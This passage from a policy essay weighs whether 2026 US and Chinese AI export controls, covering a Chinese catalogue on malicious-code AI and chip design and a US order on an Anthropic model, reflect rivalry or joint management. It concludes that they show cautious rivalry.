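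One way to judge a measure is to ask whether the government would want it even without a rival. The proposed ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code passes this test, since Chinese banks have as much reason as American ones to fear criminals who use it. The restriction on AI chip design passes less easily, as do the 12 solar technologies in the same announcement, several of which concern the mass production of silicon and panels. With this catalogue, the ministry is protecting industrial advantages as well as public safety.

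Another sign is whether a government restrains its own side, which none of these measures was designed to do. The draft catalogue limits what can leave China but lets Chinese laboratories keep building stronger models. The June order required licences only for foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. If officials thought a model was too dangerous for anyone, they would have had to restrict it at home too.

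玉渊谭天 accuses Washington of sorting countries by sensitivity and building exclusive groups, and claims that China has taken a different path. This is partly true, since the draft's thresholds are technical and apply to every destination. But the ministry also promised easier exports for joint training and technology sharing to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded. Its members would also be a privileged group, though one that is easier to join than Washington's.

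The two governments have discussed AI throughout this period. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Announcement No. 48 and the federal ban followed within weeks. China's ministry condemned the ban and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

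In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that, according to the Chinese account, AI should remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), found no such agreement in the written statements.

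Both governments have named the same danger, losing control of AI, and an incident channel could prevent a misunderstanding if an AI agent attacked a network without orders. But the public record contains no agreement on model weights, whether a common threshold, a promise to warn each other before releasing a model that is good at hacking, or a shared test. Both governments have used the figure of 10²⁶ operations, but they apparently arrived at it without negotiating. A natural first step toward managing the risk together would be to agree on what to measure, and AISI's tests of open models show that outsiders can measure hacking skill once weights are public.

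The controls do not clearly show a race speeding up either, because an export licence does not by itself make a state move faster or accept more risk. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that the two powers are in several respects running "very different races", with China promoting efficient models that are cheap or free to use. On that view, Beijing has a strong reason to let open releases continue, and the automatic licences are what one would expect if it wants foreign users more than it fears foreign rivals.

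The evidence fits cautious rivalry better than joint management or mutual closure. Washington dropped the Diffusion rule before most of it applied and the Anthropic order within a month. Beijing exempted the models that foreigners already had. Each government relaxed its controls when they threatened its own companies' sales, which limited the damage without requiring any trust. The political damage was greater than the practical damage. The June order denied China little that it could openly buy but gave Chinese officials and companies a vivid example of why nobody should rely on American AI.
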